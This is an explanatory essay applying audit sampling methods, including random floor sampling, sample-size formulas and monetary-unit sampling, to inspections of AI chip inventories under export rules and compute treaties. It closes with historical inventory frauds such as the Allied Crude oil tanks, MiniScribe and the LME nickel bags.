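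### How the rule decides which test matters more

If a rule requires chips to stay where the exporter sold them, an operator who breaks it will overstate what remains, so the inspector should focus mostly on testing existence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid license and then reroutes them. It proposes that more enforcement officers visit such facilities, where the chips' actual location would no longer match the declared inventory.

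This works only if the missing chips are still on the list. The operator in the example kept 400 nonexistent servers on its register, but an operator who had sold 400 servers could also delete their lines, and every line the inspector chose would then lead to a real server. Under an export rule, the inspector should therefore start from the exporter's list of what it shipped and require the operator to account for everything on it. Even a rough count can be useful. Avellar and Grunewald point out that if a customer has bought a very large number of chips, more than the building can hold, there has probably been a violation.

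A cap on the number of chips gives the operator the opposite incentive, to leave servers off the register. The remaining entries can all be accurate, so the main test has to be the floor-to-book one.

The book-to-floor test is still useful under a cap, because an operator can also understate the power of the servers it lists. If a line describes eight A100s but the server contains eight H100s, the register is short by about five H100-equivalents. The inspector can discover this by selecting the line and examining the server. Some treaties could also give operators a reason to overstate their stock. If every operator had to cut its declared stock by a fifth, one with 8,000 servers could declare 10,000 and then pretend to scrap the 2,000 that never existed.

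### A cap as an audit of unrecorded debts

Managers who cheat usually want their company to look richer than it is, so they list goods it doesn't have and leave out money it owes. Auditors therefore test assets for overstatement and debts for understatement, a practice called directional testing that Collings describes in *Audit Procedures (IAP)*, a note for accounting students. PCAOB's *AU Section 326*, an older American standard, follows the same pattern in its examples, illustrating existence with finished goods in inventory and completeness with notes payable (written promises to repay borrowed money).

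Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Practice Note 25*, which told British and Irish auditors how to attend an inventory count, was also mainly about evidence that goods exist. It quotes the international standard as requiring evidence about the "existence and condition" of inventory, but adds that attending a count can also provide evidence of completeness. The FRC withdrew the note in December 2018, explaining in *Withdrawal of Practice Notes 25 and 27* (2018) that the auditing standards already covered much of it. Warehouse managers seem to have more practice at looking for unlisted goods, because a company that loses track of its stock may buy the same things again. Most of the sites in GAO's 2002 study traced goods from the floor to the records to check their systems.

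An inspector enforcing a cap looks for things the operator would rather not list, and auditors face that problem mainly with debts. They can't find a missing debt by studying the company's list of debts, so they run what McGraw-Hill Education calls a search for unrecorded liabilities. AS 2315 suggests sampling payments a company makes after the date of its accounts. Say a company pays a supplier $80,000 on January 20 for parts that arrived on December 12. It already owed that money on December 31, so the debt belongs in the year-end accounts. If it isn't there, the auditor has found an omission by starting from the payment.

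Repair invoices could serve the same purpose for chips. Suppose an operator declares its servers as of December 31. The inspector samples repair invoices from January and February and looks up the serial numbers on the December register. If an invoice covers a server that arrived in October and isn't on the register, the operator left it out of the declaration.

Unrecorded debts are an imperfect comparison for hidden servers because most suppliers eventually ask to be paid, which tends to bring the debt to light. Nobody outside has a similar claim on a hidden server, and an operator could repair it with parts from another server and never receive an invoice. The server does need electricity and cooling while it runs, which gives inspectors other things to look for. They will still probably find a cap harder to check than a rule on location, and inventory auditing will help them less than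 debt auditing.

### Drawing a random sample from the floor

A random sample normally starts from a numbered list of everything that could be in it. A floor-to-book test can't use the register as that list, because the inspector is testing the register. The inspector can instead number the places in the building where a server could be and sample from those, so a server can be selected whether or not the operator has listed it.

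The inspector first needs a reliable map of the racks. The operator's own map is a sensible start, but an operator could hide servers by leaving their racks off it. Both AS 2315 and the international sampling standard, as AUASB reproduces it, require every item to have a chance of selection. The inspector should therefore walk every aisle with the map, add any missing racks, and number them all. Two people could probably do this for a few thousand racks in a morning. Large warehouses already work from such maps. One distribution center in GAO's 2002 study had mapped its 710,000 square feet on a spreadsheet, and its counters scanned a bar code at each location.

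Suppose the hall has 2,500 racks with four places in each, and 9,900 of the 10,000 places contain servers while the other 100 are empty. The inspector numbers the places from 1 to 10,000, starting at the bottom of rack 1, and has a laptop draw random numbers. If it draws 6,318, the inspector goes to the second place from the bottom in rack 1,580, because the racks before it contain places 1 to 6,316. The inspector then reads the serial number there and looks it up. If the place is empty, the inspector notes this and draws another number. If the rack is locked, the operator has to open it, because drawing again would let the operator decide which servers to keep out of the sample.

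Picking a rack at random and then a server in it would give some servers a better chance of selection than others. A server alone in its rack would be four times as likely to be picked as one in a full rack of four, and an operator who knew this could keep its unregistered servers in full racks. If the inspector instead numbers the standard height units marked on the racks and draws one at random, taller servers are more likely to be picked because they cover more units. One solution is to count a draw only when it lands on a server's lowest unit.

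Servers outside the racks need places on the plan too. The inspector can add each box in the storeroom and each position on the repair bench to the end of the numbering, or check all of them if there are few. The inspector should draw the numbers after movement in the hall has stopped and not give the operator the whole list in advance.

Many inspectors would find it easier to walk down an aisle and point at servers. Auditors may do something similar, because AS 2315 permits haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system but without deliberate preference. This is weaker against an operator who can prepare the room. Someone choosing by eye tends to pick servers at chest height, near the end of an aisle, with clean labels, so an operator who has watched one inspection could put its unregistered servers at the top of the farthest racks. Letting the guide choose is even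 worse, since the guide may know which servers to avoid.

An unregistered server is equally good evidence whether the inspector picked it by eye or at random. But the inspector needs a random sample to generalize from finding nothing wrong, or to estimate how many errors there are in the whole hall. In the Air Force audit, GAO used a random sample of records at Eglin to estimate that about 24 percent of all the recorded items were missing (95 percent confidence interval, 16 to 34 percent). It called its floor samples "nongeneralizable" and made no such estimate from them, even at Standard Aero, where three-quarters of the selected items failed. An inspector could reasonably make the random draw first and then add a few servers that look suspicious, keeping the two sets of results separate.

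### Chips in places the inspector doesn't enter

A floor-to-book test covers only the rooms on the inspector's plan. GAO's 2002 guide reminds companies to include the receiving dock, the shipping area, truck trailers and outside warehouses in their counts. In a data center, the inspector should also check rooms under construction. Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centers for hidden rooms where an operator could keep undeclared chips. A simple first step would be to compare the building's inside and outside measurements.

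None of this helps if the chips are in another building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, would have continuous monitoring at declared sites, and its commentary cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors as a precedent. But an inspector stationed at a declared data center can't see an undeclared one. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq, where, according to Avellar and Grunewald, its early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In audit terms, the agency had been sampling the recorded items. It later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities.

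To find chips elsewhere, the inspector has to sample from a source that would include them even if the operator left them off the register. AS 2315 gives the example of a company that ships goods without recording the sales. An auditor won't find those sales in the sales ledger but may find them by sampling the shipping documents. For chips, the best such source is probably the factory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that it would be difficult to build a plant that makes untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. Nearly every advanced chip should then be in a known manufacturer's production records. An inspector with those records could draw serial numbers from them, ask who holds each chip now and where it is, and seek an explanation for any chip that is on nobody's register.

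A central registry of chip owners could serve the same purpose if chips were registered at the factory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes random audits of a registry of each advanced chip's successive owners, with inspections from chip plants to data centers. It argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a data center that can train a leading model needs so many chips. That seems right for chips registered when they were made, but the audits would miss older chips whose owners never registered them.

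Obtaining outside records and deciding whether to trust them is a separate job, but the inspector can quickly judge whether a source is worth sampling. The operator shouldn't have written it, or at least shouldn't be able to change it now, and leaving a chip off the register shouldn't also remove it from the source. The operator's own delivery log usually fails this test, because anyone who leaves servers off the register will also leave them out of the log. Records from suppliers of other specialised data center equipment are better. Baker and colleagues list them, along with satellite and infrared images, among the ways to find hidden sites, but warn that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small clusters, which makes such sites harder to find.

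The inspector can also sample from an old register if they kept a copy, since the operator can no longer alter that copy. They can draw servers from last year's register and ask where each one is today, including those the operator has since deleted as scrap. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that officials verify the disposal of any chip that an owner declares broken or obsolete, to prevent it from being quietly resold. If officials did this, each deleted server in the sample should have a disposal record, and a server without one may still be running somewhere else.

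## How many items to check, and monetary-unit sampling

Once inspectors know which list to draw from, they have to decide how many items to check. Checking more items reduces what PCAOB's AS 2315 calls sampling risk, the possibility that the auditor would have reached a different conclusion by testing every item. This risk is easy to calculate if the draws are random, so a government and an operator could agree on a sample size before anybody visits the site.

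### The chance of finding a false line

In the simplest design, every line on the register has the same chance of selection and the inspector never draws a line twice. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 servers on the register do not exist. The first server drawn is real with probability 9,600/10,000. If it is, 9,599 real servers remain among 9,999 lines, so the second is real with probability 9,599/9,999, and so on. Multiplying the first 74 of these fractions gives the probability that all 74 servers are real, about 0.048. An inspector who checks 74 lines therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

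For a register of N lines with D false ones, the chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the sample is a small part of the register, each draw hardly changes the odds for the next, and a simpler formula is close enough:

1 − (1 − D/N)^n

The chance drops quickly when fewer lines are false:

| False lines among 10,000 | Chance that 74 checks find at least one | Chance that 294 checks find at least one | Checks needed for 95 percent |
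|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95% | over 99.9% | 74 |
| 100 | 53% | 95% | 294 |
| 10 | 7% | 26% | 2,588 |
| 1 | under 1% | 3% | 9,500 |

These figures come from the exact formula. The simpler one gives 299 checks instead of 294 to find at least one of 100 false lines, and 2,995 instead of 2,588 to find at least one of ten. Its numbers are higher because it assumes the same line can be drawn twice. The IAEA also uses an approximation to plan its nuclear inspections. It aims for a set probability of finding at least one defective item whenever the defects add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a state would need for a bomb. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* tested the agency's formula and found that using the exact one would never reduce the sample by more than three items in any case relevant to its inspections.

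The floor-to-book test needs its own sample. In the same example, 300 of the 9,900 servers in the hall were not on the register. That is about 3 percent instead of 4, so the inspector needs to check 97 servers from the floor for a 95 percent chance of finding an unregistered one. Checking only 74 would give about a 90 percent chance. The two tests together require 171 checks.

The size of the register has little effect on how many lines the inspector must check. If 4 percent of the lines are false, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one takes 71 checks on a register of 1,000, 74 on one of 10,000 and still 74 on one of 100,000. AS 2315 similarly tells auditors that the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. Sampling therefore saves a lot of work at large sites and little at very small ones. In a room with 40 servers,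 two of them false, the inspector would have to check 31 for the same chance of finding one, and might as well check all 40.

Plant-health inspectors have the same problem with shipping containers. NAPPO, the North American plant protection body, gives them tables based on the exact formula. For instance, a sample of 20 items from a lot of 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of revealing an infestation rate of 14 percent. NAPPO also warns that sampling "can never prove that a pest is truly absent", only that infestation is below some level with known confidence. Likewise, an inspector who finds a real server for each of 74 sampled lines can say that probably fewer than about 4 percent of the register's lines are false, but not that the register is accurate. NAPPO's usual confidence level is 99 percent for plants that will be planted and 80 to 95 percent for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers, presumably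 because a pest on a living plant can do more damage.

Repeated visits help detect small shortfalls. If ten servers are missing and stay missing, an inspector who draws 74 fresh lines each month has about a 59 percent chance of finding at least one within a year. But the formula assumes that the inspector recognises every false item. If convincing fakes fool the inspector half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the 400 falls from 95 percent to about 78 percent.

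### Giving each unit of computing power an equal chance

Auditors care more about a false invoice for $1 million than one for $100, so many use monetary-unit sampling, in which each recorded dollar, rather than each line, has the same chance of selection. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for audit software, gives the example of a $1,000 item, which is four times as likely to enter the sample as a $250 item. *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method* (Lakis and Masiulevičius, 2017) calls monetary-unit sampling the most widely used statistical method in auditing.

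A chip inspector can replace the dollars with H100-equivalents. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 of them, in 12,500 servers with eight H100s each. The inspector first sets a tolerable misstatement, say 5,000 H100-equivalents, which is the largest error in the total that the inspector is prepared to leave undetected. The inspector also chooses a risk of incorrect acceptance, which is the risk that the sample will support the declaration even though 5,000 or more H100-equivalents are missing. A common choice is 5 percent.

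Each level of risk has a reliability factor, which Lakis and Masiulevičius put at 4.61 for a 1 percent risk and 0.7 for a 50 percent risk. For 5 percent it is 3.00. The factor is the average number of false units that the sample would contain if the error were exactly as large as the tolerable misstatement. When a random sample should contain three false units on average, the chance that it contains none is about e^−3, or 5 percent. The sample size is therefore

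100,000 × 3.00 / 5,000 = 60

An example in AS 2315 is consistent with this. If an auditor can tolerate a 5 percent error rate and finds no errors in 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. The exact chance of 60 clean items at that rate is 0.95^60, or 4.6 percent.

To pick the servers, the inspector divides 100,000 by 60 to get a sampling interval of about 1,667 H100-equivalents. A computer then chooses a random start between 1 and 1,667, say 1,205. The inspector goes down the register, adding up the declared computing power line by line, and selects the server that brings the running total to 1,205 or more. The inspector then adds the interval to 1,205, selects the server that brings the total to 2,872 or more, and repeats this to the end of the register.

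The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2013) has officials who audit the EU's regional spending put the list in random order before selecting items at a fixed interval. This is worth doing in a data hall. With four servers to a rack and eight H100s to a server, an interval of 1,664 H100s would select every 208th server. If the register followed the order of the racks, every selected server would be on the same shelf of its rack, and an operator who knew the interval could put the fakes on the other three shelves.

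A single server is far smaller than an interval of 1,667, but a whole site can be larger. Suppose a country declares a million H100-equivalents in 40 data centers and inspectors can visit about ten. With an interval of 100,000, they are certain to select a site that declares 250,000, because at least two selection points fall inside it. The European Commission has auditors separate out items larger than the interval and examine all of them. The auditors then add any errors they find in these items to the total without extrapolating them, because they didn't sample this group. In the Commission's worked example, 24 of the 3,852 projects are larger than the interval and account for about a third of the €4.2 billion spent.

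### When one server is half empty

If all 60 servers contain what the register lists, the inspector can accept the declaration. Now suppose that one of them contains four H100s instead of eight. Auditors call the false share of an item its taint, which here is 50 percent. Because each selected server represents one interval, the inspector projects the taint across that interval:

0.5 × 1,667 = 833

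So the best estimate is that 833 H100-equivalents are missing from the whole declaration. The true number could easily be higher, and the inspector calculates an upper limit to allow for that. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample* builds the limit from two parts. The first, called basic precision, applies even if the sample contains no errors, and equals the reliability factor times the interval, or 5,000. The second is an amount added for each error, equal to the error's taint times the interval times an increment.

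The increment comes from the reliability factors. At 5 percent risk, the factor rises from 3.00 with no errors to 4.75 with one, so the increment for the first error is 1.75. Both factors are easy to check. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which comes from an AICPA guide, gives upper limits of 2.4 percent for no errors in 125 items and 3.8 percent for one. Multiplying each by 125 gives 3.00 and 4.75. The upper limit for the half-empty server is therefore

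5,000 + (0.5 × 1,667 × 1.75) = 6,458

This exceeds 5,000, so the declaration fails. But the best estimate is only 833, well within the tolerable amount, so HighBond goes too far in telling its users to conclude in such a case that the account is materially misstated. The European Commission's rule is better because it has three outcomes. If the upper limit is below the tolerable error, the auditor accepts the total. If the projected error is above the tolerable error, the auditor concludes that the total is materially wrong. If the tolerable error lies between the two, the auditor doesn't have enough evidence and needs to do more work. The Commission's €4.2 billion example has this third outcome, with a projected error of €41 million, a tolerable error of €84 million and an upper limit of €127 million. A chip inspector in that position should report that the visit did not verify the declaration,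 a much milder finding than that the declaration is false.

HighBond's software counts understatements as zero when it calculates the upper limit, so they can't offset overstatements. It makes sense to treat surplus chips the same way. Otherwise, an operator could offset missing chips by planting a few extra ones where the inspector might look.

### Allowing for honest mistakes

An inspector who expects some errors should plan for a larger sample. The usual method multiplies the expected error by an expansion factor, which the European Commission gives as 1.6 for 95 percent confidence, and subtracts the result from the tolerable misstatement. If the inspector expects 1,000 H100-equivalents to be missing, the sample size is

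100,000 × 3.00 / (5,000 − 1.6 × 1,000) = 88.2

which rounds up to 89. The interval shrinks to about 1,124 and the basic precision to 3,371. One half-empty server now adds 983, for an upper limit of about 4,354, and the declaration passes. A wholly missing server would add 1,966, for a limit of about 5,337, and the declaration would fail.

So 29 more checks make room for half a server. Whether this is enough depends on what honest operators' registers look like. Suppose an operator really has lost track of 1,000 H100-equivalents, all of them in wholly missing servers. A sample of 89 then has a 59 percent chance of including at least one, and the operator fails. An inspector who wants to fail fewer honest operators has to decide in advance how many missing servers to allow in the sample, and enlarge it to match:

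| Wholly missing servers allowed in the sample | Servers to check | Chance that an operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents missing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45% |
| 1 | 95 | 25% |
| 2 | 126 | 13% |
| 3 | 156 | 7% |

In every row, an operator with 5,000 chips missing has just under a 5 percent chance of passing. The extra checks only protect honest operators from false alarms. AS 2315 treats this "risk of incorrect rejection" as a matter of efficiency, because an auditor who wrongly doubts a figure will ordinarily do more work and reach the right answer. This rarely does a company much harm, but a false alarm about a government's chips could do lasting damage to a treaty, so it would be reasonable to make 156 checks at a site where 60 would satisfy an auditor.

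Research on real accounts also supports larger samples. *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* summarises a 1982 study by Duke, Neter and Leitch, who tested eight statistical methods on four sets of accounts and found that decisions based on 100 items tend to carry high sampling risks. Another study in the bibliography covered 55 audits of customers' debts and 26 of inventory, and found that error rates varied greatly and tended to be much higher for inventory. High error rates make monetary-unit sampling less suitable, because according to HighBond it works best when less than about 5 percent of the items are wrong. If a data center's register is as poor as some of the Air Force records, the inspector should send it back for correction before drawing a sample.

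Several papers in the bibliography compare the usual upper limit with alternatives and find that it tends to be higher than necessary, so some operators fail although the evidence would support passing them. More recent methods also let the inspector look at the results while the work is going on. This is risky with an ordinary sample, because an inspector who keeps adding servers until the results are good enough to pass gives a dishonest operator several chances, and the true risk rises above 5 percent.

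*Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) describes a test that avoids this problem. The inspector draws units at random one at a time and keeps a score that starts at 1. For a tolerable error of 5 percent, one version of the test multiplies the score by 1.042 for each server that is correct, by 0.62 for each that is half empty and by 0.2 for each that is completely missing. The inspector accepts the declaration as soon as the score reaches 20. If 5,000 or more H100-equivalents are missing, the chance that the score reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the inspector continues.

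With these multipliers, a perfect site passes after 73 checks, one half-empty server raises that to 86, and one wholly missing server raises it to 113. The perfect site needs 13 more checks than under the fixed plan, but a single mistake no longer prevents a site from passing. The inspector has to choose the multipliers before starting. An operator might object to a visit with no fixed end, so the agreement would need to set a maximum.

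*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) adds a refinement that suits small sites. At any point, the total error must be at least what the auditor has already found, and at most that amount plus everything still unchecked. The method combines these limits, which are certain, with the statistical ones. If an inspector has checked 38 of 40 identical servers and found them all in order, at most 5 percent of the declared power can be missing.

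### Halls with several generations of chips

When every server has the same declared power, monetary-unit sampling selects servers with equal probability, as simple random sampling does. The methods differ when a hall contains chips of different power. Suppose the 100,000 H100-equivalents consist of 10,000 servers with eight H100s each and 7,500 with eight A100s each, and each A100 counts as a third of an H100. The H100 servers then account for 80,000 H100-equivalents and the A100 servers for 20,000.

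An operator who wants to overstate the total by 5,000 could invent either 1,875 A100 servers or 625 H100 servers. With 60 equal-chance draws from the 17,500 lines, the inspector would almost certainly find one of the 1,875, but would have an 89 percent chance of finding one of the 625. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 83 draws. With monetary-unit sampling, 60 draws give a 95 percent chance of finding a false unit whichever servers the operator invents, because 5 percent of the declared units are false either way.

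The IAEA's sampling plans assume that every item in a group holds the same amount of nuclear material, although in practice the amounts vary. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who exploits this variation by emptying as few items as possible to obtain a significant quantity. Similarly, an operator with mixed chips would invent only servers of the most powerful type. Weighting each server's chance of selection by its computing power removes that advantage.

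A shortage is also easier to detect if the operator spreads it across many servers. Removing one accelerator from each of 5,000 H100 servers takes away 5,000 H100-equivalents, but in a hall of 12,500 such servers, a sample of 60 would include about 24 with an empty slot. Removing all eight accelerators from each of 625 servers takes away the same number, but the sample would include only about three of those servers. An operator trying to avoid detection would therefore falsify whole servers, which the 95 percent figure already assumes. The inspector still has to open the cases, because a label check would miss all 5,000 empty slots.

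HighBond cautions that favouring large items may lead an auditor to miss problems in small ones that are material when added together. This concern seems overstated when the auditor is checking for a shortage of computing power. If nonexistent A100 servers add up to 5,000 H100-equivalents, a sample weighted by computing power is as likely to include one of them as it would be if they were listed as H100 servers. HighBond's point is stronger where a rule is based on the number of chips instead of their power. A smuggler who sells 1,000 A100s has diverted only about 333 H100-equivalents, so an export inspector concerned about each illegal sale should draw servers with equal probability.

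### What the method can't select

Monetary-unit sampling is meant to find values that are too high, so according to Lakis and Masiulevičius it suits assets better than debts. It can never select an item with a recorded value of zero or a server that isn't registered, so the inspector has to look for unregistered servers on the floor.

Servers that are on the list but understated are almost as hard to find. If the register describes a server as having eight A100s, it counts for 2.67 H100-equivalents and has a third of an H100 server's chance of selection. If it really contains eight H100s, the inspector is less likely to check it, even though it is the kind of server that checks on a computing-power cap are meant to find. An operator could even keep working servers out of the sample altogether by listing them as broken, with no computing power.

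Lakis and Masiulevičius report a suggestion to add a small constant to every zero value so that those items can be selected, but they don't think it solves all the method's problems. A chip inspector has a better option, because a server's case limits what can be inside. Under a cap, the inspector could weight each listed server by the most powerful set of accelerators that its case, power supply and cooling could support. A supposedly broken server would then count as much as a working one. But the usual upper limit wouldn't help evaluate the results, because it counts understatements as zero. It would be simpler to treat any understated server as a finding in its own right and investigate it.

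### Judgment instead of statistics

Auditors don't have to use any of these formulas. AS 2315 also allows nonstatistical sampling, in which the auditor uses professional judgment to decide how many items to test. It says that either approach can provide enough evidence if the auditor applies it properly, and that a nonstatistical sample should be at least about as large as an efficient statistical one. The PCAOB says that statistical methods help auditors measure whether they have enough evidence, but that training people and designing the samples costs money.

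In practice, auditors mostly rely on judgment. Lakis and Masiulevičius cite 2007 survey data in which only 5.3 percent of Lithuanian auditors used statistical methods, and report that nonstatistical sampling is also more common than statistical sampling in other countries.

Authorities disagree about whether auditors can extend the results of a judgmental sample to items they didn't test. Lakis and Masiulevičius argue that they can't. AS 2315 requires auditors to project the errors whether or not the sample is statistical. The European Commission also has auditors project the errors from a nonstatistical sample, but points out that they can't calculate an upper limit on the total error, so they don't know how confident to be. In its example, auditors examine the four largest of a program's 36 projects and seven of the other 32. They project the errors and find the total acceptable, but their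 confidence in that result "is unknown". The Commission wants auditors to avoid nonstatistical sampling wherever they can and keep it for very small populations, with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 items.

Chip inspectors should follow the Commission. Cost is a weak objection for them, because an agency that inspects one kind of equipment can design a sampling plan once and use it everywhere. They also need a defensible number more than auditors do. An auditor who tests 40 items on instinct has to satisfy a supervisor and perhaps a regulator, but an inspector who does the same in a foreign data center invites complaints that 40 servers were too few to clear an ally, or that the selection was unfair to a rival.

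Judgment is still useful for deciding what to examine in addition to the random sample. Under AS 2315, auditors should examine every item for which they aren't willing to accept any sampling risk, and sample the rest. A chip inspector might examine every server that arrived in the last month, or every one the operator has moved since the previous visit.

### How much missing computing power is tolerable

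The calculations so far have used a tolerable misstatement of 5 percent, a figure an auditor might choose. Under AS 2315, that figure depends on how large an error would be material to investors. Most investors would make the same decision if a company's inventory were worth $48 million instead of $50 million.

Computing power doesn't work like that. Five percent of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 5,000, and what somebody can do with 5,000 H100s doesn't depend on how many others the operator owns. By Shavit's estimate for PaLM, 5,000 H100s could train about 60 such models in a year. PaLM dates from 2022 and a treaty today would worry about much larger models, but an inspector still needs to start from the amount of hardware that would matter and work back to the sample size. For a declaration of 100,000, the formula gives these results:

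| Tolerable shortage, in H100-equivalents | Sample size |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 3,000 |

The last sample would cover almost a quarter of the 12,500 servers, though an inspector who never drew the same server twice would need somewhat fewer. If a shortage of 100 matters, tamper-evident seals or continuous monitoring would probably be a better use of the money than opening thousands of cases.

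Arms-control inspectors already choose their thresholds this way, as the IAEA does with its significant quantities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) applies the same idea to chips. It rearranges the formula from the start of this section and replaces the number of false lines with the number of chips that a serious violation would require. If a violation needs 10,000 chips out of 600,000, inspectors have to examine about 137 a year for a 90 percent chance of catching it. In a deliberately extreme case, with 2.5 billion chips in the world and violations that need between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips annually. By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year in its physical inventories.

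If the threshold is a fixed number of chips, doubling the stock doubles the number of chips that inspectors must examine. An auditor who tolerates a fixed percentage of error can keep the same sample size as the client grows. A treaty that specified a percentage would also keep the work from growing, but only because the violation it allowed would grow with the stock.

A country with several data centers could also spread a shortage among them. AS 2315 has auditors set a lower tolerable misstatement for part of an account than for the whole, so that undetected errors in different parts don't add up to a material one. Baker makes the same point about margins of error in chip verification. Suppose a country has 20 halls, each with 100,000 declared H100-equivalents, and 250 are missing from each, or 5,000 in all. Sixty checks in one hall have only a 14 percent chance of finding anything, but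 the 1,200 checks across all 20 halls have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false server. The inspectors don't need larger samples to limit the national shortage to 5,000, but somebody has to evaluate the results together. If each team excused one missing server as a clerical error and passed its own hall, the national shortage could go unnoticed.

The 5 percent risk needs as much thought as the threshold. Auditors often accept a much higher risk in their samples because they have other evidence. The appendix to AS 2315 illustrates this with a formula:

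sample risk = overall risk / (inherent risk × control risk × risk that other tests fail)

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls, and control risk is the chance that its controls would fail to stop the error. An auditor who wants an overall risk of 5 percent, and who puts inherent risk at 100 percent, control risk at 50 percent and the risk that other tests fail at 30 percent, can accept a 33 percent risk that the sample misses a material error. For the 100,000 H100-equivalents, that would reduce the sample from 60 servers to about 22.

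A chip inspector should be reluctant to use a smaller sample because of the operator's controls or other tests. Multiplying the risks makes sense only if they are independent, and a cheating operator also runs the controls and may supply the data for the other tests, as happened at McKesson & Robbins. An inspector who suspects the operator should set control risk at 100 percent and reduce the sample only for evidence that the operator could not have arranged. If that evidence had a 50 percent chance of exposing the shortage, the sample could have a 10 percent risk of missing it, which would require checking 47 servers.

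The parties should write the figures they choose into the agreement. HighBond's *Calculating sample size for a monetary unit sample* warns users not to adjust the inputs just to get a smaller sample. A team with one day left and 30 servers still to open would be strongly tempted to do so, since doubling the tolerable shortage to 10,000 would halve the sample and leave no more servers to open.

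## How companies have faked inventory under audit

Random sampling works only if the inspector can recognise a false item, the operator can't predict which items the inspector will choose, and nobody alters the results afterwards. Companies have violated each of these conditions to deceive auditors and other inspectors, usually with simple methods.

### False contents

In the early 1960s, Tino De Angelis's company, Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, leased 139 storage tanks in Bayonne, New Jersey, and borrowed heavily against the oil it claimed to keep in them. A subsidiary of American Express inspected the tanks and signed certificates for the oil, which the lenders accepted as proof. According to Time's *The Man Who Fooled Everybody*, one of De Angelis's men would climb a tank, drop in a weighted tape measure and shout down to the inspector on the ground that the tank was 90 percent full. Some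 tanks held water under a thin layer of oil, and many were empty. Pipes connected the tanks, so the men could pump the same oil from one to another over a weekend.

The inspectors' main mistake was letting the borrower take the measurements. Checking more tanks the same way would only have produced more false readings. Inspectors who lowered the tape themselves would have found the empty tanks but not the water, because a tape shows the depth of any liquid. Finding the water required a sample from the bottom of the tank. The subsidiary also had a reason not to inspect too closely. Allied paid it up to $20,000 a week, and according to Fortune (2024), the subsidiary had made money in only ten of the 19 years before 1960.

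The lenders could have discovered the fraud by comparing certificates, without visiting Bayonne, because at one point Allied had loans against three times as much oil as its tanks could hold. But the lenders were competitors and never did so. Some of the certificates were also fake. De Angelis stole blank American Express receipts and forged others, according to MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history*. Allied went bankrupt in November 1963 after betting wrongly on the price of soybeans, and the receivers found that the oil was missing. Creditors lost well over $100 million. Some details remain uncertain, and a 1972 court opinion on Leagle, a legal reporting site, describes the facts as "still shrouded in mystery".

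MiniScribe, a Colorado disk drive maker, had less stock in the late 1980s than its books showed. In 1991 the SEC accused 16 former executives and employees of covering this up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Accuses 16 of Fraud at MiniScribe* (1991), the alleged scheme included shipping boxes of bricks to distributors as disk drives. Some of the defendants also allegedly repacked written-off scrap parts and counted them as good stock. The SEC put the total overstatement of profit at more than $58 million from 1986 to 1988. StorageNewsletter (2019), citing a 1993 indictment, says the bricks were used to boost the inventory figures, while Time's *Who's Counting?* says the company counted them as sales.

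An auditor at MiniScribe's own warehouse would not have seen bricks already shipped to a distributor. Writing to the distributor might not have helped either, because a distributor that hadn't opened the boxes could confirm in good faith that it had received disk drives. The scrap would have been on the premises, but an auditor who opened a box of it would have found real drive parts. Only someone who tested the parts, or knew a lot about disk drives, could have told that they were worthless.

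New managers uncovered the fraud, and MiniScribe filed for bankruptcy protection in January 1990. A jury ordered its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, to pay $200 million in damages over faulty audits. In June 1992 Coopers & Lybrand, several former MiniScribe executives and an investment company agreed to pay creditors and shareholders $128.1 million.

A more recent deception involved a warehouse company instead of an auditor. The London Metal Exchange (LME) trades contracts backed by metal in registered warehouses, and documents called warrants confer ownership of that metal. In March 2023 the LME cancelled nine warrants for 54 tonnes of nickel in Rotterdam. *The return of the London Metal Exchange's nickel curse* (Home, 2023) reported that the bags contained stones. Quartz valued the missing nickel at $1.3 million, or 0.14 percent of the exchange's live nickel stock.

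Warehouses typically weighed bagged nickel only once, on arrival, according to Engineering News' *LME to require warehouses to feel their nickel bags after heist*. Farchy, Hunter and colleagues (2023), in *JPMorgan's mystery 'nickel' rocks*, explain that warehouse staff usually checked the seals but didn't look inside. The receipts stated only what the bags were "said to contain". The stones were discovered when two trading companies took delivery of some bags whose weights didn't match the paperwork. It was unclear whether the bags had arrived full of stones or a thief had emptied them later. The warehouse company, Access World, thought theft more likely because it had a record of weighing the bags when they arrived. If so, somebody had got past the seals and later seal checks had missed it. An inspector who relies on seals to avoid reopening servers would face the same risk.

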